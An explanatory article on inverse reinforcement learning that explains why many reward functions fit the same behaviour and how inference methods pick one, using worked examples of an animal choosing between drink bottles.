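# Inferring a Reward Function from Behaviour, and Whether Reward Signals Track What They Are Meant to Reflect

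## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour, and what would the true reward be?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in the form that machine learning still uses. They had in mind engineers who want a machine to learn a skill from someone who already has it, and scientists who want to know what reward a natural system is maximising.

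Inverse reinforcement learning gets its name because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the rule is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that nobody has an equally obvious rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. But plenty of people can show how to do these tasks. An animal has no designer to ask, and its behaviour may be most of the evidence a researcher has.

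Suppose an animal lives on sweet, nourishing liquids, and each day a researcher offers it two bottles and records which one it drinks from.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$: how hungry the animal is, and what the two bottles hold;
- a set of actions $A$: drink from the left bottle, drink from the right one, or wait;
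- a transition law $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which says how good action $a$ is in state $s$ at that moment;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

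"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

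An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The long-run value of a single action adds what the action yields now to what it leads to:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Much of the later difficulty arises because choices depend on $Q$, the sum of the two terms in this formula, while the observer wants to infer only the first term, $r$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate from future reward the fundamental challenge of the subject.

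An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest long-run value. Typically that means one action per state, always the same, and real agents don't behave like that. The same hungry animal in front of the same bottles drinks from the left one today and the right one tomorrow. So most work assumes a softmax policy, which takes better actions more often without ever ruling out the worse ones:

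$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. Suppose one bottle is worth 1 more than the other in the long run, and the animal has to drink from one. At $\lambda = 1$ it picks the better bottle about 73% of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.25$ about 98%. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the optimal one.

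This policy has two versions, which use a different $Q$ in the formula. In the first, "Boltzmann rationality", $Q$ is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the second, the agent maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them. The optimal value then satisfies $V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rough justification for the second version, which is that someone with limited powers of reasoning is less likely to adopt a plan that one slip would ruin. For example, a traveller may take the direct train even though the route with changes is slightly faster when every connection works.

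### The same problem in reverse

In the inverse problem, the observer has everything except the reward function $r$. Ng and Russell sought to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour was optimal. They treated the case where the observer knows the whole policy of the demonstrator, the agent being observed, and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. In every case they found what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

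Cao and colleagues usefully divide the work into two tasks. The first is the statistical task of estimating the policy and the transition law from data. The number of times the hungry animal drank from the left bottle, divided by the number of times it was hungry, estimates how often it chooses that bottle when hungry. The transition law can be estimated by the same kind of counting. If the demonstrator follows a softmax policy and can get from any state to any other, every state-action pair keeps recurring, and both estimates converge on the truth. The second task, which more data cannot help with, is the inverse problem proper: inferring $r$ from the exact policy and the exact transition law.

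The second job also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. For example, the model might assume that the demonstrator is optimal or that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy. Without such a model, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

Cao and colleagues trace the question of how to infer a reward from behaviour to the early years of optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone observing an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists came to the question separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Shum's *Lecture notes* on the paper describe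 Zurcher's trade-off as one between paying a fixed cost now for a new engine and paying rising maintenance costs on the old one. In the simplest version, replacement becomes worthwhile at a cutoff mileage. The economist sees when Zurcher replaced an engine and infers the costs that would make that timing sensible.

Zurcher could make different choices for two buses with the same mileage. Rust attributed this to things Zurcher knew about each bus that did not appear in the data. If those hidden considerations follow a Gumbel distribution, Zurcher's choices look to an outsider exactly like a softmax policy, even though each one was the best available. The explanation now common in machine learning is that the agent itself prefers to randomise. Rawat and Rust, who compare the two explanations, find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. Both explanations give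 the same choice probabilities, so those probabilities cannot show which one is right.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Copying the policy would be simpler than inferring a reward. Suppose sugar water is always on the left and plain water on the right, and the animal nearly always goes left. A copy of its policy is "go left". If the bottles are swapped and the animal has time to notice, the copy will still go left, while an observer who had inferred a reward for sugar water would correctly predict a move to the right. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for inferring a reward because it can in principle carry over to a new transition law, whereas a copied policy is tied to the one under which the demonstrator acted.

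Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift whenever the government changes the rules they live under. The problem arises in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so there was little record of how Danes behave under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same people would do at other rates. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how accurately the preferences were estimated.

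The words "in principle" matter because many rewards fit the same policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this leaves it unclear whether a learned reward will transfer. A reward that perfectly reproduces the animal's behaviour with the bottles in their old places may predict the wrong behaviour once the bottles are moved.

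How much it matters whether an inferred reward is the true one depends on its use. Google Maps engineers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and according to Rawat and Rust, the recommendations built on it improved route quality by 16–24%. As long as the routes are better, it makes little difference whether the function captures what drivers really care about. Skalse and Abate similarly hold that the inferred preferences must be the demonstrator's own if the aim is to understand what someone wants, but not if it is to imitate them. Understanding what someone wants requires an account of what the "true" reward is.

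### Three candidates for the ground truth

Writers use "true reward" and "ground truth" for different things. For the animal at its bottles, there are at least three candidates. The first is the reward signal, the quantity the animal receives and learns from, which here is sweetness on the tongue. The second is the goal, which is whatever the animal's choices aim at and would still aim at if circumstances changed. The third is the target, the thing in the world that the signal ought to reflect. Here the target is calories, on the simple assumption that a taste for sweetness evolved because sweet things fed the animal's ancestors.

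The literature fairly often mixes up the reward signal and the reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) remarks that some texts on reinforcement learning treat the two as identical, while in others the signal gives only limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the second approach, using one symbol for the true reward of a state and another for the reward that the agent observes. When the agent is artificial, its designer's goals can be what the reward signal is meant to reflect. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* considers a designer who must find a reward function for the agent that serves the designer's goals.

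The gap between the reward signal and the agent's goal is more contentious. In textbook reinforcement learning there is no gap, since the agent maximises the reward it receives. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained with deep neural networks will not come to care primarily about their reward signal, because reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asks whether the theory's reward function corresponds to anything in living creatures like us.

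While sweetness and calories go together, none of this shows in the animal's behaviour. Score each liquid on both, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

| Liquid | Sweetness (signal) | Calories (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain water | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar water | 1 | 1 |
| Water with a calorie-free sweetener | 1 | 0 |

If the first two liquids were the only ones, a reward for sweetness and a reward for calories would give the same number to every drink. They would therefore give the same values and the same policy, so we couldn't tell from the animal's choices which of the two it "really" wants.

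Then someone fills a bottle with sweetener and sets it next to the sugar water. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the animal must drink from one of the two, and the choice has no later consequences. If its goal is sweetness, it should drink from each bottle half the time. If its goal is calories and it can tell which liquid contains them, it should choose sugar water about 73% of the time. Its goal might also be something else, such as a flavour it grew up with that only sugar water had.

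But an even split would not quite prove that the goal is sweetness. An animal that wants calories and believes every sweet drink is nourishing would also split its choices evenly, at least until it learned better. The same ambiguity can arise with machines. *Reward Function Design* observes that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught doing so.

### Where unlimited data leads

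Suppose the researcher could watch forever. The reward function, or set of reward functions, that an inference method settles on as its data grow without bound is its limiting reward. Skalse and Abate give a compact way of writing this down. Let $r^*$ be the reward that really drives the demonstrator, $g$ the real process that turns a reward into behaviour, and $f$ the observer's behavioural model. With unlimited data the observer knows the behaviour $g(r^*)$ exactly, and the method ends up with a reward $\hat r$ that would produce the same behaviour under the model:

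$$f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$$

Nothing in this equation forces $\hat r$ to equal $r^*$.

Even when the model is right, so that $f = g$, several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Villin and colleagues measure it by how much the demonstrator's policy changes when the reward changes slightly. If the policy does not change at all, no number of trajectories will help. One such change to the reward is potential shaping, which gives each state a score and adds to each reward the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one. Another is any change to the reward in states that the demonstrator cannot reach. Before the sweetener arrived, having a bottle of it was such a state. The limiting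 reward was then a set containing both sweetness and calories, and a method that reported only one of them would have chosen it because of some built-in preference, not because of the data.

If the model of how the animal chooses is wrong, even unlimited data can lead to a single false answer. For example, an animal might drink from the left of two bottles 73% of the time out of habit, though both hold the same sugar water. An observer who assumes a softmax policy with $\lambda = 1$ and no habits will infer that the left bottle is worth about 1 more than the right. The real difference is zero, but more observation would only narrow the error bars around 1. In other cases no reward fits the behaviour, as when the model allows only fixed choices and the animal's choices vary. The result then depends on the details of the inference method.

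Finally, if the model is right and only one reward fits, the observer has found $r^*$, the reward behind the animal's choices. This is the animal's goal, but it is also the target only if the animal pursues what its signal ought to reflect. An observer who was certain that the animal drinks for sweetness would still not know that sweetness once indicated calories. To learn that, they would have to study what the liquids contain and how the animal came to like them.

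## Why do many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

Some rewards fit any behaviour. If every action in every state earns the same amount, every policy is optimal, including the one observed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching an optimal agent in more environments does not rule out a constant reward. An indifferent agent can behave like one with strong preferences, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh don't require a method to recognise indifferent agents, and their definition of success accepts any answer when the true reward is constant.

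Under their definition, the units of reward also don't matter. Suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtract 1 from each and divide by 3, and the rewards become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An optimal agent behaves the same way with either set in every possible environment. Amin and Singh treat this as only a question of how to write the reward down. They take more seriously the ambiguity between rewards that fit the recorded behaviour equally well but would lead to different behaviour in some environment.

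Many different rewards can explain the behaviour of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, because its choices show only which action is best, not by how much. An animal that always drinks sugar water rather than plain water might find it slightly better or a thousand times better. Any agent's policy is also optimal under a reward of 1 for whatever it already does and 0 for anything else. That reward is useless as an explanation, since it tells us only that an animal that always goes to the left bottle likes going left.

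### Potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards during training to guide the learner, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer was potential shaping. If $\Phi(s)$, the "potential", is the score of state $s$, the new reward is

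$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the reward may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the present state and the action.

Suppose an animal can be hungry or fed, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and someone gives being fed a score of 10 and being hungry a score of 0. Becoming fed now earns an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, each further step of being fed earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and becoming hungry again earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. If the animal becomes fed, stays fed for one more step and then becomes hungry again, the discounted extra rewards add up to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0. They cancel even though they seem to describe a very different animal, one that likes becoming fed but dislikes staying fed.

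The same thing happens on any trajectory. The score of each state along the way enters twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it takes its next action, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the trajectory gets longer, $\gamma^{n}$ shrinks towards zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change its current state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action there, and $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This changes neither the best action nor a softmax policy, which depends only on the differences between action values in the same state. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case in which every state has the score $-c/(1-\gamma)$.

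Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that do not have this form. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for every step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away from it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth. Potential shaping prevents this by taking the bonus back when the agent moves away from the goal.

They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer assumes nothing about the environment. This guarantee is convenient for a designer, but an observer cannot detect from behaviour any addition to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged.

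### The missing value function

The converse is about what works in every environment. An observer usually has one environment, with a known transition law, and wants to know exactly which rewards fit there. For softmax policies, Cao and colleagues answered this question. They use the version in which the agent values the entropy of its choices. Putting that version's formula for $V(s)$ into the softmax formula and taking logarithms gives

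$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward must be

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

where $v$ is the agent's value function. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and the transition law $T$, but has no information about $v$. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues establishes that none is to be had. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function $v$ whatever. The formula then yields exactly one reward function for which $v$ is the value function and the observed policy is optimal, once the agent's taste for entropy is counted.

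Most of the proof shows that $v$ is the value function of the reward it generates. Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the true value function and $v$, divided by $\lambda$. In the state where the gap is smallest, it is at least $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the gaps in the possible next states, and so at least $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where the gap is largest shows that the largest gap cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

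Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state, which are the values of $v$. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards, and even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves 100 numbers free. The formula gives one reward function for each choice of $v$, and together these make up the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour under the assumed model.

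This freedom is potential shaping again, with $\Phi$ equal to $-v$ and the next state's score averaged over the transition law. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) states that two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by this kind of shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models like the one of Harold Zurcher's engine replacements.

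### An example with two states

Take an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Both actions always work. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. An observer has watched the agent for a very long time and knows that it moves out of A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. Here are three of the rewards that the formula gives:

| State and action | Probability | Reward if $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=0$ | Reward if $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=2$ | Reward if $v(A)=2$, $v(B)=0$ |
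|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.22 | 1.78 |
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| B, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 | −2.61 |

When $v$ is zero everywhere, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities. Moving has the higher reward in A, staying has the higher reward in B, and neither place is better than the other. When $v(B) = 2$, being in B is itself good, so both actions there have higher rewards than either action in A. In the last column, A is the better place to be, but the agent still leaves it because the reward for leaving is so high.

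All three rewards produce the same policy. For the odds of moving from A to be four to one, the long-run value of moving must exceed that of staying by 1.39. The first reward gives the whole 1.39 immediately. The second gives 0.39 immediately and 1 later, which is the value of 2 for being in B, discounted by half. The third gives 2.39 immediately and subtracts 1 later. An observer can infer only the total from the behaviour, not how much of it is immediate.

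The three rewards do imply different values for starting in B. Under the first, the agent would give up nothing to start in B rather than A, and under the second it would give up 2. But the agent never chooses where it starts, so its behaviour can't show which value is right. Watching it for longer under this transition law won't help, though watching it under a second one can.

### Rewards for what happens next

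In the two-state example, each reward depends only on a state and an action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, even more rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose the nozzle on an animal's left-hand bottle sticks half the time, so that a lick brings either a mouthful or nothing. The animal might get a reward of 1 for every lick, or 2 for a mouthful and 0 for a dry lick. Either way, the average reward for a lick is 1, so the animal makes the same choices.

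Skalse and colleagues use the term "redistribution over next states" for any change to the reward that keeps its average over next states the same for every state and action. The reward for a transition that never happens doesn't affect that average, so it can be any number.

An observer who knew every long-run value $Q(s,a)$ still could not tell the two animals apart, because $Q$ contains only the average. Skalse and colleagues show that everything computed from $Q$, including every policy discussed so far, has the same ambiguity, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

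Many papers replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. Skalse and Abate explain that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under the transition law used to compute the average. Repairing the nozzle changes that law, so the two rewards are then no longer equivalent.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Behaviour is only one source of information about a reward. A person might also score whole trajectories or say which of two is better. Such comparisons are a popular way to train AI systems on human judgements. Skalse and colleagues worked out what a range of sources leave undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. In the table, an impossible transition is one the transition law rules out, and an unreachable transition is one the agent can never get to from its starting states.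 A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. The last column applies the results to the four rewards of the two-state example, assuming the agent can start in either state.

| What the observer has | What stays open | Free numbers among the four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | 4, within limits |
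| A softmax policy, in either version | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states | 2 |
| The total reward of every trajectory | Shaping with a score of 0 in every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same score in every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | 0 |
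| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero; rewards for impossible transitions | 1 or more |

The first two rows differ in whether the policy determines how much worse the agent's less preferred actions are. For an optimal policy, any function $v$ can be the value function, as long as the rewards make the best actions reach exactly $v$ and every other action fall short of it by any amount. A softmax policy fixes each action's shortfall at $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. In the two-state example, an agent that always moved out of A and always stayed in B would leave both values and both shortfalls undetermined.

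Assuming that the reward depends only on the state narrows this down, but not by much. Amin and Singh restate the exact condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of state rewards $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ holds those for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state, so the condition means that no other action in any state would lead to next states with a higher average value. In the two-state example it reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Half of all possible pairs of rewards satisfy this, including the pairs in which A and B have the same reward.

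An optimal agent's trajectories reveal even less about its reward than its policy does, because the agent never visits some states. If it starts in B and always stays there, the observer learns only that A isn't worth going to. A softmax agent, by contrast, eventually tries every action in every state it can reach.

Scoring or comparing trajectories removes the redistribution problem because the person can see which next state occurred. With the sticky nozzle, a scorer would give the mouthful a higher mark than the dry lick. Comparing short fragments narrows down the reward further. The shaping term $\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)$ fades away over an endless trajectory but remains at the end of a short fragment, so shaping changes the comparison between fragments that end in different places. At the extreme, a judge compares a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth exactly 0, and so reveals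 the reward for that step. It is hard to imagine asking a person to compare a step with nothing, so the zero in the last column is more a theoretical limit than a practical prospect.

### Why noise can carry information

The table shows that, surprisingly, noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones, and a softmax policy is more informative than an optimal one. Mistakes in the noisy comparisons and the softmax policy help identify the reward because how often they happen depends on how much worse the wrong option is.

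In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a judge who compares two trajectories with total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$ prefers the second with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1) + \exp(\beta G_2)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliable the judge is. With $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. An observer with enough comparisons can work backwards from the percentage to the gap. A judge who never makes mistakes picks the better trajectory 100% of the time in both cases, which reveals the order and nothing else.

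Noise in an agent's choices helps identify its reward only if the noise depends on the reward. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random makes as many mistakes when the best action is slightly better as when it is much better. Its behaviour therefore provides no more information about the reward than that of an agent that never makes mistakes.

I don't think an observer should rely on this too heavily in practice, and Skalse and colleagues themselves stress that it depends on the exact form of the noise.

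People's mistakes may have other causes, such as tiredness or habit, and then the percentages no longer measure gaps in reward. Large gaps are also hard to measure. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 10 produces about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons, so a data set of ordinary size would contain none and could not distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Two rewards that fit the same data may work equally well for a given purpose. Skalse and colleagues consider a data source good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result when used for that purpose.

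Suppose the learned reward will be used to choose a policy in the environment where the data came from. Potential shaping lowers the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, the average score of the starting state. Redistribution does not change the totals. So all the rewards that fit a softmax policy rank every possible policy in the same order. Someone who picks the wrong reward from the feasible set will still pick the right policy, or, if they can't find the best one, will still recognise the better of two others. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is not a problem for the standard behavioural models, as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned.

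With an optimal demonstrator, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how the others rank. The earlier agent, which always moves out of A and always stays in B, shows why. One reward that fits its behaviour gives 1 for each of these actions and 0 for the others. Another is the same except for a penalty of 4 for leaving B. The agent never leaves B, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the penalty. But the two rewards disagree about worse policies. Starting from A, always staying earns 0 under both, while always moving earns a total of 1.33 under the first and −1.33 under the second. This matters because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy and end up with another one.

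Even noiseless comparisons can fail to identify the best policy. If a judge ranks sugar water above milk and milk above plain water, that ranking doesn't settle whether to take the milk or a bottle that holds sugar water half the time and plain water the other half. When actions have uncertain results, the best policy depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which can't be determined from their order alone. If the judge also ranked such gambles, those rankings would determine the relative sizes of the differences. Only the scale, the rewards for unreachable transitions, and shaping with the same score in every starting state would remain undetermined.

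Someone may want to infer a reward to learn what the agent likes, rather than to choose a policy. The three rewards in the two-state example rank all policies identically but differ on whether B is a good state to be in, which may be all that person wants to know.

Rewards that explain the same behaviour can also make different predictions when the transition law changes. Suppose the sticky nozzle is on the animal's left bottle, and a right bottle works reliably and is worth 1.5 per lick. While the nozzle sticks half the time, the left bottle is worth 1 on average, and with $\lambda = 1$ the animal prefers the right one 62% of the time. A reward of 1 for every lick on the left and a reward of 2 for every mouthful fit this behaviour equally well, but they predict different choices after someone repairs the nozzle. If the reward is for licks, the left bottle is still worth 1 and the animal's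 preference stays the same. If it is for mouthfuls, the left bottle is now worth 2, and the animal should prefer it 62% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition law differs from the old one, for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average under the new law. For example, if the repaired nozzle works 90% of the time, a reward of −12.75 for a mouthful and 14.75 for a dry lick still averages 1 per lick under the old law but −10 under the new one.

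The theorem holds only because it allows rewards of any size, including absurd ones like these. If every reward must lie between -2 and 2, then moving the nozzle's success rate from 50% to 51% can change the average by at most 0.04. A small change in the transition law is therefore less dangerous than the theorem implies, as long as the observer can rule out extreme rewards on some grounds other than the behaviour, which doesn't rule them out.

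Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action does not help either. This removes redistribution, but it makes potential shaping risky. Shaping is safe under every transition law only if the agent receives the score of the state it actually reaches. A reward of the form $r(s,a)$ instead includes the next state's average score, calculated with the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and rewards that ranked all policies the same way can rank them differently.

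## How do inference methods choose one reward from the many that fit?

The quickest way to get a single reward from behaviour is to take the logarithm of each choice probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ perfectly fits any softmax agent with policy $\pi$ and $\lambda = 1$. Under this reward, every state has value $\log \sum_a \exp(\log \pi(a \mid s)) = \log 1 = 0$, so future states add nothing to $Q(s,a)$. This means $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the softmax of $Q$ is the policy that the observer started with.

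Rawat and Rust call the log-policy reward the trivial estimator and use it to warn that a reward can fit all the behaviour and still be false. Suppose an animal crosses its cage to drink sugar water. Under the log-policy reward, steps away from the bottle are unpleasant in themselves, and the animal doesn't care where it ends up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to copying the policy directly.

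Testing the reward on fresh behaviour from the same environment doesn't help identify the right one either, since a good copy of the policy would also pass. Rawat and Rust mention a 2008 model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample. The model predicts well, but that isn't evidence that its reward function matches what the drivers want.

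Many rewards fit the behaviour equally well, so every method needs a further assumption to choose one. The earlier two-state example shows how much the inferred reward depends on that assumption. In that example, the agent leaves A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

### The widest margin

Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the demonstrator's choices beat the alternatives by as much as possible. They assumed an optimal demonstrator and, in the simplest case, a reward $R(s)$ for each state. Finding it is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

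- The observed action in each state must be at least as good as every other action, and every reward must lie between two limits that the analyst sets.
- Subject to that, the programme maximises the gap between the observed action and the next best one, added up over all states, minus a penalty $c$ times the total size of the rewards.

The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

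Suppose an agent always moves out of A and always stays in B, and the reward limits are −1 and 1. The gap in each state is $R(B) - R(A)$. For any penalty $c$ below 2, the programme returns 1 for B and −1 for A, and for any penalty above 2 it returns zero for both. The behaviour is equally consistent with a difference of 0.2, and the programme returns a difference of 2 under the smaller penalties only because that is the largest the limits allow.

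Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than any alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and no list of features includes everything the demonstrator cared about.

### A prior over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The analyst starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. A softmax model gives the probability of the recorded choices under each reward, and Bayes' rule combines the two. For two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and data $D$,

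$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r_1)}{P(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

If both rewards produce the same policy, the first ratio on the right is 1 no matter how much data there is. An analyst who starts out thinking $r_1$ is three times as plausible as $r_2$ will still think so after a million observations. The data can rule out rewards that don't fit, but the choice among the rest depends only on the prior.

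Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the reward chosen by Ng and Russell's margin method is the most probable one under a prior that peaks sharply at zero. People who use the margin method are therefore assuming a prior, though they may not realise it. A Bayesian can report the whole distribution over rewards rather than a single reward, which shows how much remains uncertain.

### Maximum entropy

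The method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 describes each step by a list of features, such as the minutes and kilometres that a stretch of road takes. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the task is to find the weights:

1. Add up each feature along the demonstrator's trajectories, discounting later steps, and take the average.
2. Guess a weight for each feature.
3. Compute the softmax policy for the resulting reward, and the feature totals that this policy would produce.
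4. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model does, lower the weight of any that it collects less of, and go back to step 3 until the totals match.

Many policies would match the totals. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. This is also the softmax policy that makes the recorded choices most probable.

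But this principle selects only a policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the entropy term gives each reward a unique policy, but that several rewards can still produce the same policy. The list of features has to narrow these rewards to one. If the only feature is "being in B", the method gives it a weight of 2.77. If the only feature counts 1 for each trip from A to B and −1 for each trip back, the weight is again 2.77. Both rewards fit perfectly, although the first values being in B and the second values moving there from A.

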